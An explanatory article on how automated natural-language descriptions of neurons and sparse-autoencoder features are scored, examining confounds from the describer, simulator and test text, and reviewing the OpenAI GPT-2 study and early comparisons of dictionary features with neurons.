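# Separating description quality from unit quality when neurons and sparse features are compared

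## What a description score measures

A description score measures how well a short plain-language text predicts when one internal part of a neural network is active. Such scores are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the insides of a trained network produce its behaviour. Early work in this field was done by hand. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of recurrent networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A modern language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, too many to inspect this way. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4 to generate descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Later work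 has largely followed the same general procedure.

Researchers also use the scores to decide whether to interpret a model through its own neurons or through the features found by a second, sparser network trained on the model's activations. (The word "unit" covers both neurons and features.) Higher scores for feature descriptions may mean that features are easier to understand, but that depends on everything else that affects the scores.

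### Neurons and their polarity

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, carries one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Part of every layer is an MLP, or feed-forward layer, with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds a fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to that number. The activation is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden vector, before the projection back to the residual stream.

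In a plain MLP, such as that of GPT-2, the activation is

a = f(w · x)

where x is the residual stream at the token, after a normalising step, w holds the neuron's input weights, and f is a fixed function like ReLU, which passes positive values and sends negative ones to zero. (GPT-2 has a smoother version that dips slightly below zero.) Such a neuron detects one direction in x, and its large activations are all positive.

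Most newer models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

a = Swish(g · x) × (w · x)

Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that stays near zero unless x points along g. The second factor can be positive or negative. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out that when g · x is large and positive and w · x is far from zero, the activation is strong and has the same sign as w · x. The same neuron therefore adds its output vector to the stream in some contexts and subtracts it in others. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models in their study all have neurons of this type, and the Gemma models have a close variant.

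A neuron's polarity is the sign of its activation, and a neuron can respond to different things on its positive and negative sides. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, show a neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose highest activations are on text about the eastern Sierra and beers from the east coast, and whose lowest are on text about Portland and Puget Sound, in the Pacific Northwest. They therefore describe the positive and negative sides of each of the model's 458,752 neurons separately. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the earlier OpenAI procedure began by setting negative activations to zero. This loses little information in GPT-2, but in a gated neuron it discards one whole side of the behaviour. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, list the neglect of negative activations as a common weakness of scores based only on activations.

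### Polysemanticity and sparse dictionaries

Many neurons respond to several things that have no evident connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in very small networks trained on artificial data. A layer can have only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. But if each property a network needs to represent is rarely present, the network can store more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap somewhat. The overlaps cause interference, which stays tolerable because two overlapping properties seldom occur together. A single neuron then helps represent many properties and looks polysemantic. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list it as one. Polysemantic neurons are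 consistent with it but don't prove it, since a network with enough dimensions to represent every property separately could still use one neuron for two of them.

If the properties do lie along overlapping directions, a suitable method might recover them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active entries, or latents, out of a long list. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it computes

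c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. Each row of the matrix M is a direction, and each entry of c gives the strength of that direction in x. The first term of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, which pushes most entries of c to zero, and the constant α sets the balance between the two. A feature is one such latent.

A transcoder has the same form and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the input of an MLP layer and train it to reproduce that layer's output:

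z = ReLU(Ex + b),  y = Dz + d

with loss ‖MLP(x) − y‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The autoencoder summarises what the model holds at one point, whereas the transcoder stands in for a step of its computation. Features in the transcoder are the entries of z.

Features from either network differ from neurons in ways that matter for scoring. The ReLU keeps their activations from going below zero, so they have a single polarity, and they are inactive most of the time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs in which fewer than 60 latents are active at once, and the largest of these SAEs has about 131,000 latents. A neuron usually has a non-zero activation on almost every token, and much of that activity is weak and hard to put into words.

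### From activations to a correlation

The steps follow the same order for any unit. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, first ran the subject model, the model under study, over 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They recorded the unit's activation on every token and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They took five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations as exemplars, showed them with their activations to a describer, in their case GPT-4, and asked it to suggest when the unit fires.

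The description then went to another model, the simulator, along with ten fragments that the describer had not been given. The simulator has no information about the unit except the description, and it must predict an activation for each token. It assigns a probability to each of the numbers 0 to 10, and the prediction is their average weighted by those probabilities. OpenAI's public interface did not provide these probabilities for GPT-4, so Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct for the same reason.

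The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between prediction and fact. Write aₜ for the real activation on token t, pₜ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages. Then

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

with each sum running over all tokens of all test fragments together. A perfect match gives 1, unrelated predictions give about 0, and predictions that go the wrong way give a negative value. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes that multiplying every prediction by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves r unchanged, so the simulator needs to get the pattern right and not the level. (Some later pipelines ask a scorer for yes-or-no judgments instead, about whole passages in detection and about marked tokens in fuzzing.)

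Ten random fragments of 64 tokens make only 640 tokens, and a unit that is rarely active may not fire strongly on any of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drew five of their ten test fragments from the unit's most active fragments and five at random. This mixture is called "top-and-random", and the proportions vary. Choi and colleagues took 20 top fragments and five random ones. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture introduces bias, but explain that it reduces variance without simulating hundreds of fragments per unit, which would take a lot of compute.

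Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report another reason for OpenAI's choice. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that covers everything it does, and the developers wanted to know whether their method would work without that obstacle. This is reasonable for testing a method but awkward for comparing neurons with features, because polysemanticity is supposed to be what separates them. A test that relies on the strongest activations can miss the weaker ones, where the neuron's other meanings lie. Cunningham and colleagues repeated their scoring on random fragments only and got much lower values for every kind of unit.

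Top-and-random text also makes part of the correlation easy to get. Chen looked at 400 GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's published data, where the top fragments come first in each file. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five fragments and none after them, with no information about what the neuron responds to, scores 0.227. GPT-4's published simulations, which use the descriptions, score 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, but it shows how much correlation a predictor can get by separating the two kinds of fragment, without any information about individual tokens.

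Broad descriptions benefit from the same arrangement. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a unit that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't". Given the description "the word stop", a simulator could mark every "stop" and still reach a high correlation, because nearly every "stop" in the top fragments follows "don't". Choi and colleagues include random fragments to penalise descriptions that are too broad, but five random fragments will often not contain the word.

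### One description, two scores

A small calculation shows how the score depends on the simulator. Suppose a neuron has the real activations below on six tokens, and two simulators receive the same description of it.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | |
| First simulator | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Second simulator | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 |

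The real activations average 2.5, and their squared deviations from that average sum to 87.5. For the first simulator, the numerator of the formula is 75 and the squared deviations of the predictions sum to 67.3, so r = 75/√(87.5 × 67.3), or about 0.98. For the second, r = 45/√(87.5 × 38), or about 0.78. The second simulator scores lower because it predicts 4 on a token where the neuron is inactive and only 2 on a token where the neuron is at half strength. The scores differ by 0.2 even though the neuron and the description are the same.

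Suppose tokens 3 and 5 in the example belong to unrelated subjects, and a different description mentions only the subject of token 3. A simulator that follows this description faithfully predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and scores 0.88. A description that misses one of the neuron's two meanings therefore scores higher than a complete description used by the second, weaker simulator, which scores 0.78. Adding six tokens on which the neuron is silent, and for which the second simulator correctly predicts zero, raises that simulator's score to 0.81, even though its predictions for the original tokens are no better.

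Choi and colleagues got different average scores for the same automatic descriptions of 100 neurons when they changed the simulator: 0.61 with a small model they had fine-tuned for the task and 0.38 with a larger model they had only prompted. They expected the fine-tuned simulator to do better because it was trained for the task. They also warn that it may have learned links between wording and activations that no human reader would see. If so, some of the difference has little to do with how well a person would understand the neuron.

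### What else moves the score

*NeuronScope* (2026) writes the score as Score(E, 𝒟), a function of a description E and a held-out dataset 𝒟. For comparing kinds of unit it helps to go further back, because the description is itself the result of several choices, and the simulator is one more:

score = S(unit, exemplars, describer, selection, scorer, test text)

The describer here includes its prompt and any training it has had, and "selection" means the rule for choosing among several drafts.

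Exemplars affect which patterns the describer can detect. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the most active passages tends to produce concise, specific descriptions that fit those passages but miss the rest of the unit's behaviour. Sampling evenly from all levels of activation covers more, but sometimes makes the description too vague to mean much. The layout of the exemplars also matters. Choi and colleagues got lower-scoring descriptions when they listed each token beside its activation value, as OpenAI had done, than when they only highlighted the active tokens.

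Selection can have a very large effect on a single unit's score. Choi and colleagues print five drafts from the same describer for one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A draft about technical or official documentation scores 0.01, and one that lists word fragments containing "ab", as in "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scores 0.86. The other three score 0.04, 0.08 and 0.28. Keeping the best of the five gives this neuron a score of 0.86, while picking one at random would give about 0.25 on average.

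Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of these influences in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored SAE features in two models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the describer and the wording of the description, and compared the resulting spread with the spread between three SAE designs. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small research model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. They also computed an intraclass correlation, the share of variance that reflects lasting differences between features. It was 0.86 when only the wording changed, 0.57 when the describer changed, and about zero when only the draw changed, so a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next.

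Averages over many features were more stable than individual scores, though even they ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora. The study has limits that matter for neurons, since it covers only features and uses one scorer throughout. The gap between a neuron and a feature could well be wider than the gap between two SAE designs. Still, the results make a difference of 0.1 between two papers hard to interpret without knowing how the text for each was sampled.

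When two studies differ in both the unit and the simulator, the two causes are confounded, and a difference in scores cannot be assigned to either. Suppose one group reports 0.61 for neurons with a fine-tuned simulator and another reports 0.50 for features with a prompted one. The simulator could account for the neurons' higher score. The neuron descriptions of Choi and colleagues fell from 0.61 to 0.38 when the simulator changed, and a similar drop here would put the features ahead. In terms of the function S, the difference can be attributed to the unit only if the other inputs are the same on both sides. A matched comparison uses the same exemplar selection, describer and scorer for neurons and features. Even then, a shared rule can affect the two differently. For example, setting negative activations to zero leaves a feature's activations intact but removes the negative half of a gated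 neuron's.

### Bad descriptions and units that resist description

If neurons still score low in a well-matched comparison, either the describer failed to find good short descriptions that exist, or the neurons respond to such a mixture of things that no short description would fit.

Puri and colleagues show examples of both poor descriptions and features that are hard to describe. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt", so new text about belts written from that description fails to activate it. A better description would fix this. Another feature's description correctly captures its main concept, but many of the feature's strong activations occur on unrelated text. A third feature responds to the word "each" and to various other common words. Rewording the descriptions of the last two features would not help much, but making them longer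 might. Puri and colleagues accept a unit with several unrelated meanings as long as its description covers all of them. *NeuronScope* likewise gives a polysemantic neuron several descriptions. Whether a unit counts as describable therefore depends partly on how long its description may be.

A single score cannot separate the two explanations. With the scorer and test text fixed, a high score shows that a good description exists, but a low score shows only that this describer did not produce one with these exemplars and this many drafts. Four of the five drafts for the "ab" neuron would have made it look nearly impossible to describe. Trying more drafts can raise the best score found, but it cannot prove that no better description exists.

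Some units also have a simple role that a description of their input will not capture. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it follow no simple pattern. A description can also predict a unit's activations without identifying its role. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a possible neuron that is active on full stops. The description "full stops" would predict its activations well and so score well, but it would not show whether the neuron prepares the model to start the next word with a capital letter or counts sentences.

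## GPT-4 describes GPT-2 neurons (OpenAI, 2023)

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which OpenAI published on 9 May 2023, is the source of the low neuron scores that later researchers try to beat. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of every neuron and then acted as the simulator that tested each description. The mean score was 0.15, according to the lecture slides *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI").

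Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the predictions account for, so a description with a score of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activity. Scores vary widely around the mean. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 but described most of them as not very interesting. It also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not describe correctly.

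### Exemplars and test text

OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data. For each neuron, OpenAI showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token, so an excerpt could be included even if the neuron was inactive on the other 63 tokens.

*大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining large language models"), a Chinese summary of the paper, describes the prompt. OpenAI rescaled each neuron's activations to whole numbers, with 10 for the highest observed activation. Activity below a twentieth of the maximum therefore became zero, and GPT-4 could not distinguish it from no activity. If fewer than 20% of an excerpt's tokens had non-zero values, the prompt listed those tokens again separately. The prompt also included a few researcher-written descriptions of other neurons as worked examples.

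OpenAI scored descriptions either on five random excerpts ("random-only") or on five top and five random excerpts ("top-and-random"). Atkinson and Feucht call the random-only results quite low and the top-and-random results more encouraging. The published scores of individual neurons are top-and-random scores.

A more expensive test, ablation scoring, shows how much this choice matters. OpenAI replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved. The score is

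1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

where "change" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. A score of 1 means that the simulated neuron does the real one's job perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. OpenAI found that correlation and ablation scores rise together on average, and used correlation for the rest of the paper because it is much cheaper. But even simulations with a correlation of 0.9 had average ablation scores of only 0.6 on top-and-random text and 0.3 on random text. A description can apparently track a neuron's peaks closely and still miss much of what the neuron contributes on ordinary text.

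### Changing the description

OpenAI also varied parts of the pipeline, which gives some idea of why the scores were low. In one experiment, human contractors wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-4, and the mean score rose from 0.15 to 0.18.

GPT-4 clearly missed some short descriptions that people found. It described one neuron as responding to general concepts, titles and partial terms, where a person noticed that the neuron fires after a spelling mistake. It described another as responding to numbers, ordinal terms and possessive constructions, where a person saw that it responds when a pattern in the text is broken. The small gain of 0.03 does not show that most GPT-2 neurons lack a good short description, because the contractors were not an upper limit on what a describer can do. Transluce later reported much higher neuron scores, in a different model, with a describer and a simulator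 trained for the task.

Revision addressed a different weakness. The top excerpts given to GPT-4 show where a neuron is active, but they rarely include the near misses that would show a description to be too broad. OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples, ran them through GPT-2 XL, and had GPT-4 revise the description based on the real activations. In an example from the lecture slides, GPT-4 first described a neuron as responding to "all". New sentences containing "all" did not activate it strongly, so GPT-4 changed the description to "not all".

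OpenAI reports that revising the descriptions raised their scores. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI also found that highly activating excerpts were more effective exemplars than random ones.

More capable describers also got higher average scores, though Atkinson and Feucht say the improvement was slow. The layout of the exemplars can produce a difference of similar size. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues tested four alternatives to OpenAI's original token-by-token list, again on GPT-2 XL. The best, "Summary", shows the excerpt as ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens, and uses 959 tokens per prompt instead of 2,338.

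| Describer | Format | Score, random neurons | Score, neurons above 0.35 in OpenAI's data | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 0.096 | 0.242 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 0.125 | 0.293 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 0.121 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4 | Summary | 0.124 | 0.225 | 4.40 |

With GPT-3.5 as the describer, the new format raised the mean score for random neurons by about 0.03, as much as having humans write the descriptions did in OpenAI's experiment. With GPT-4, the format made no significant difference. GPT-4 scored 0.025 higher than GPT-3.5 in the original format, but the two were level in the Summary format. This comparison is loose because GPT-3.5 described 20 neurons per layer and GPT-4 only 10. Both also described the same 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that OpenAI built to have a known correct description. GPT-4 came slightly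 closer to the right answer in every format.

The fourth column of the table is a reason for caution in selecting neurons by their scores. The neurons in that column had all scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, but their mean score was 0.228 when Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 describe them again in OpenAI's format. Lee and colleagues used a weaker simulator and left out OpenAI's refinement steps, and either change could lower the scores. Selection probably contributed too. A neuron can score above a threshold partly because its test excerpts happened to suit its description, and that advantage does not carry over to new excerpts.

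### Changing the simulator or the subject model

Larger simulators predicted activations better, but even the best did worse than humans. OpenAI's scores therefore probably understate how well a person could use the same descriptions. Because GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and simulated neurons from them, it might also have written descriptions that only GPT-4 could use. To check this, OpenAI asked people to rate competing descriptions of the same neuron while looking at its activations. People tended to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions, so the scores probably don't depend on cues that only GPT-4 understands. However, these preferences are little guide to how much two descriptions with different scores differ in quality.

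The remaining experiments varied the neurons being described. Scores fell steeply as the subject model grew, and within GPT-2 XL they fell with depth. OpenAI suggests that the two results may be connected, since a larger model has more late layers. Neurons in late layers might score lower because they mix more meanings, or because they respond to single ideas that are harder to recognise from five excerpts.

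OpenAI also trained models with other activation functions, including a sparse one, and got better scores. The choice of activation function can thus make a model's neurons easier to describe without a dictionary. Part of the gain might come from the scoring, though, because a sparse neuron is inactive on most tokens, and correctly predicting zero for them raises the simulator's score.

### Directions optimised for their own score

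OpenAI also ran the same pipeline on directions instead of individual neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. The activation of a direction v at token t is v · hₜ, where hₜ is the list of the layer's 6,400 activations at that token. A neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and all other weights zero. Of OpenAI's experiments, this one is the most similar to later comparisons between neurons and features.

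As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the procedure begins with a random direction and alternates between two operations. GPT-4 describes the direction from its top excerpts, in the usual way, and the simulator predicts activations pₜ from that description. The predictions are then held constant while the direction changes. The score is now

r(v) = correlation of v · hₜ with pₜ

and because the pₜ no longer depend on v, this is a smooth function of the weights. Its gradient shows how to adjust each weight so that the direction agrees better with its own description. The adjusted direction has somewhat different top excerpts, so GPT-4 writes a new description, and the cycle repeats.

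In layer 10, the resulting directions had a mean top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of the neurons in OpenAI's original results scored below 0.718.

This rules out the explanation that neurons scored low because GPT-4 could not write descriptions that a simulator could use, since the same models did well on a different kind of unit from the same layer. It also shows that a layer contains directions that are far easier to describe than its typical neuron, as one would expect if the model stores its properties in overlapping combinations of neurons.

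OpenAI's procedure selected the directions for the same score it then reported, so this result does not establish that directions in general are better units than neurons. Ordinary training set the neurons' weights without regard to descriptions. Selection alone could produce a similar result, since the top-scoring 1.5% of GPT-2 XL's neurons (about 4,600) also score above 0.718. OpenAI's optimisation is a more powerful form of selection because it can create a high-scoring unit where none existed.

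For fixed predictions pₜ, the direction that maximises r(v) is the one that a linear regression of pₜ on the 6,400 neuron activations would give. The procedure therefore resembles training a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a chosen property from a layer's activations. Researchers can often train successful probes for properties they choose, but a probe's success does not prove that the model uses the property. The score r(v) does not reward a direction for affecting the model's output or for covering activity that other directions miss. Sparse autoencoders are a better test in this respect because their training uses no descriptions.

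### Errors in the highest-scoring descriptions

Even among neurons, a high score guaranteed less than it seemed to. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with published scores of at least 0.8 (about the top 0.6%). They treated each description as a strict claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

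To look for cases where the neuron should have been active but wasn't, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. To look for activity the description left out, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the description. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed ambiguous ones.

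On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description (the precision), and the description covered 50% of the text on which the neuron was active (the recall). The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, described as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, was active on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

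Such errors are compatible with a very high simulation score, much as "the word stop" could score well for a unit that is active only on "don't stop". Huang and colleagues estimate how rarely the test text would expose such a mistake. Their example is a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If a fraction q of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

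1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

For one excerpt in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%, so the description would nearly always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores, so within this group a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate description. But all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range where differences are small and chance matters more, so the result doesn't mean that a description scoring 0.8 is no better than one scoring 0.1. The F1 test also penalizes descriptions for missing weak activity more than a correlation does. It treats any activation above zero as active, so a neuron that responds strongly to one thing and faintly to many others will have poor recall even if the description fits its strong responses.

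Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that matter for the model's behaviour. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. They replaced the activations of selected neurons with the values those neurons take when the prompt says 2000 instead of 2023. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. Other tasks used unit conversion, comparisons of numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

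The comparison used neurons selected in three ways: by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, at random, and by how closely each neuron's activity followed the relevant words. Neurons selected by description and score changed the model's answers about as often as random ones. The exception was neurons selected this way for numbers, which changed answers more often than random ones but much less often than neurons selected by their activity.

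Selection by activity succeeded, which shows that the layers contained neurons involved in these tasks and that GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to them. The comparison somewhat favours selection by activity, since it ranked neurons on the test inputs themselves. Even so, it found no neuron that could change an answer alone. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity fitted best, more than a thousand neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that single neurons are not the best units for understanding causal effects, but they did not run the same tests on features.

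## The first tests of dictionary features against neurons (2023–2024)

In 2023 and 2024, three studies compared dictionary features with neurons or other units, and features scored higher in all of them. Unlike OpenAI's optimised directions, these features were learned without using any descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a research model with six layers. At the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer for their study, *Towards Monosemanticity*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

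| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the features | Residual stream, each layer | MLP activations | Residual stream, middle layer |
| Dictionary size | 1,024 per layer | 4,096 | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Compared with | Residual-stream coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA | The same layer's 512 neurons | MLP neurons |
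| Units scored | 150 of each kind | 162 by a person, far more by Claude | 100 features, 100 neurons |
| Describer | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Opus |
| Scorer | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Opus |
| Test text per unit | 10 fragments of 64 tokens | 60 fragments of 9 tokens | Same method as Bricken and colleagues |

Each study used the same describer and scorer for both the features and the units they were compared with. Describer confounding is therefore a much weaker objection here, but it still applies because a describer can suit one kind of unit better than another. For example, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude eight worked examples written by people, all of which they describe as held-out features. If none of the eight was a neuron, the examples showed Claude how to describe a sparse unit with one theme but not a neuron with several themes.

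### Features and the coordinates of the residual stream

For their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream, so the comparison does not include MLP neurons. In Pythia-70M, the residual stream is a vector of 512 numbers. They compared the autoencoders' features with the 512 coordinates of that vector, random directions, and the directions produced by two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent of each other as possible.

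Features scored well above the alternatives in the early layers, but ICA did about as well in layer 4, and features were barely ahead in the final layer. Scores also varied a lot between features. The first five features of the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The two highest-scoring features were for the letter W and (mainly) the number 5, and GPT-4 described the lowest-scoring one as "actions performed by a subject or object".

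Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in late layers, or that late features may be more complex and easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. For example, one feature in the last layer makes the model predict a closing parenthesis. Features in early layers may also be unusually easy to describe. The residual stream initially encodes little more than the current token, so a dictionary trained there can find many features for single words or characters, which take only a few words to describe.

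The coordinates of the residual stream are a fairly easy baseline to beat. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which makes the model somewhat more likely to use that neuron for something in particular. No such function acts on each residual stream coordinate separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found these coordinates no easier to describe than random directions.

The group's interim report from July 2023, *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, had a different result for layer 2. The coordinates scored as high as the features on the usual mixture of top and random fragments, but when the group scored the two kinds of fragment separately, the features scored higher on both.

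The explanation is that some coordinates stay high through a whole passage, such as one made up mostly of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then tells the simulator which fragments are active, but nothing about the differences between tokens within a fragment. How much correlation this earns depends on the unit. If the simulator predicts one constant for the top fragments and a lower one for the random fragments, with equally many tokens of each, then

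r = (m₁ − m₀) / 2σ

where m₁ and m₀ are the average real activations in the top and random fragments and σ is the standard deviation over all tokens. Suppose a coordinate alternates between 6 and 10 in its top fragments and between 0 and 2 in the random ones. The averages are 8 and 1, σ is 3.84, and r is 0.91. Now suppose a feature reaches 10 on one token in ten of its top fragments and is zero everywhere else. The averages are 1 and 0, σ is 2.18, and r is only 0.23. Top-and-random scoring can therefore favour units that are active for whole passages over features that pick out single tokens. This bias works against features, so it can't be the reason for their lead in the final paper.

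### Features and neurons of the same layer

The interim report also compared features with actual neurons. The group trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on the activations of the 2,048 MLP neurons in layer 1 of Pythia-70M. The features scored higher than the neurons, but the PCA and ICA components did not. The first 30 or so principal components were easy to describe, but the rest were no better than neurons. This comparison is better matched than the residual-stream one because both kinds of unit summarise the same activations, but it covers only one dictionary for one layer and 40 to 150 units of each kind.

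In the paper itself, Cunningham and colleagues extended the test to the other MLP layers and called the results mixed. They still found many features that were easier to describe than the neurons, but many others were dead, meaning never active on the whole corpus. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score. That leaves fewer usable features than neurons, although a dictionary is meant to provide more. The early layers were an exception, and using separate matrices for the encoder and decoder kept more features alive. The researchers attribute the dead features to the MLP's nonlinearity, which keeps activations out of a large part of the space, so a feature can easily get stuck at a point where it hardly ever fires.

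Bricken and colleagues had more success with an MLP layer. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with at most 50 million for Pythia, and periodically restarted dead features. The 512 neurons in their model have ReLU activations, so their values, like those of the features, are never negative. Their comparison is the best matched of the three studies, because the neurons and features also come from the same activations in the same layer.

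One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated units without knowing which were features, using examples from evenly spaced levels of activation, including weak ones. The rubric has 14 points: up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for its fit with the active tokens, 3 for its fit with the next tokens that the unit makes more likely, and 3 for its specificity. Jermyn rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 units. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron. Each unit contributed two or three ratings on average, so the ratings are not independent, but sampling error is an unlikely explanation for a 12-point gap.

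Claude then repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It wrote a description of each unit from 49 examples at all levels of activation, and predicted activations for 60 new fragments of nine tokens. Twenty of these fragments showed the unit's most activating tokens in other contexts, so a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning would score badly if its description were only "the". The score was a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, and the Pearson correlation gave nearly the same results. Features scored significantly higher than neurons.

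Features also did better than neurons in a test of outputs, in which Claude used a unit's description to judge whether the unit would make a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

In one example from Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which a feature is active. The neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. They chose Arabic script because a computer can easily recognise it, so this example is probably cleaner than most.

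A control experiment limits what can be concluded from the automated scores. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their trained transformer and trained a new dictionary on the resulting model's activations. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. Many of them respond to a single token wherever it occurs, which is trivial to describe and predict. Among features that were not of this kind, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's did about as well as polysemantic neurons. Human ratings were higher for the trained model's features, partly because the rubric counts a feature's effects on the output, which shuffling makes meaningless.

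*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later reported that SAE features from trained and random models get similar automated interpretability scores. A higher score for features than for neurons therefore shows that the features are easier to describe, but not that they capture something the model has learned. The tests on outputs are better evidence that they do.

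### Features and neurons from different layers

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues returned to the residual stream, which is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to train on. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. They compared the resulting features with MLP neurons.

The residual stream receives the output of every earlier MLP, so a feature found there might be a copy of some neuron. Templeton and colleagues checked this on a random sample of features from their smallest dictionary and found that 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Most features are therefore not copies of individual neurons, though this alone doesn't make them easier to describe.

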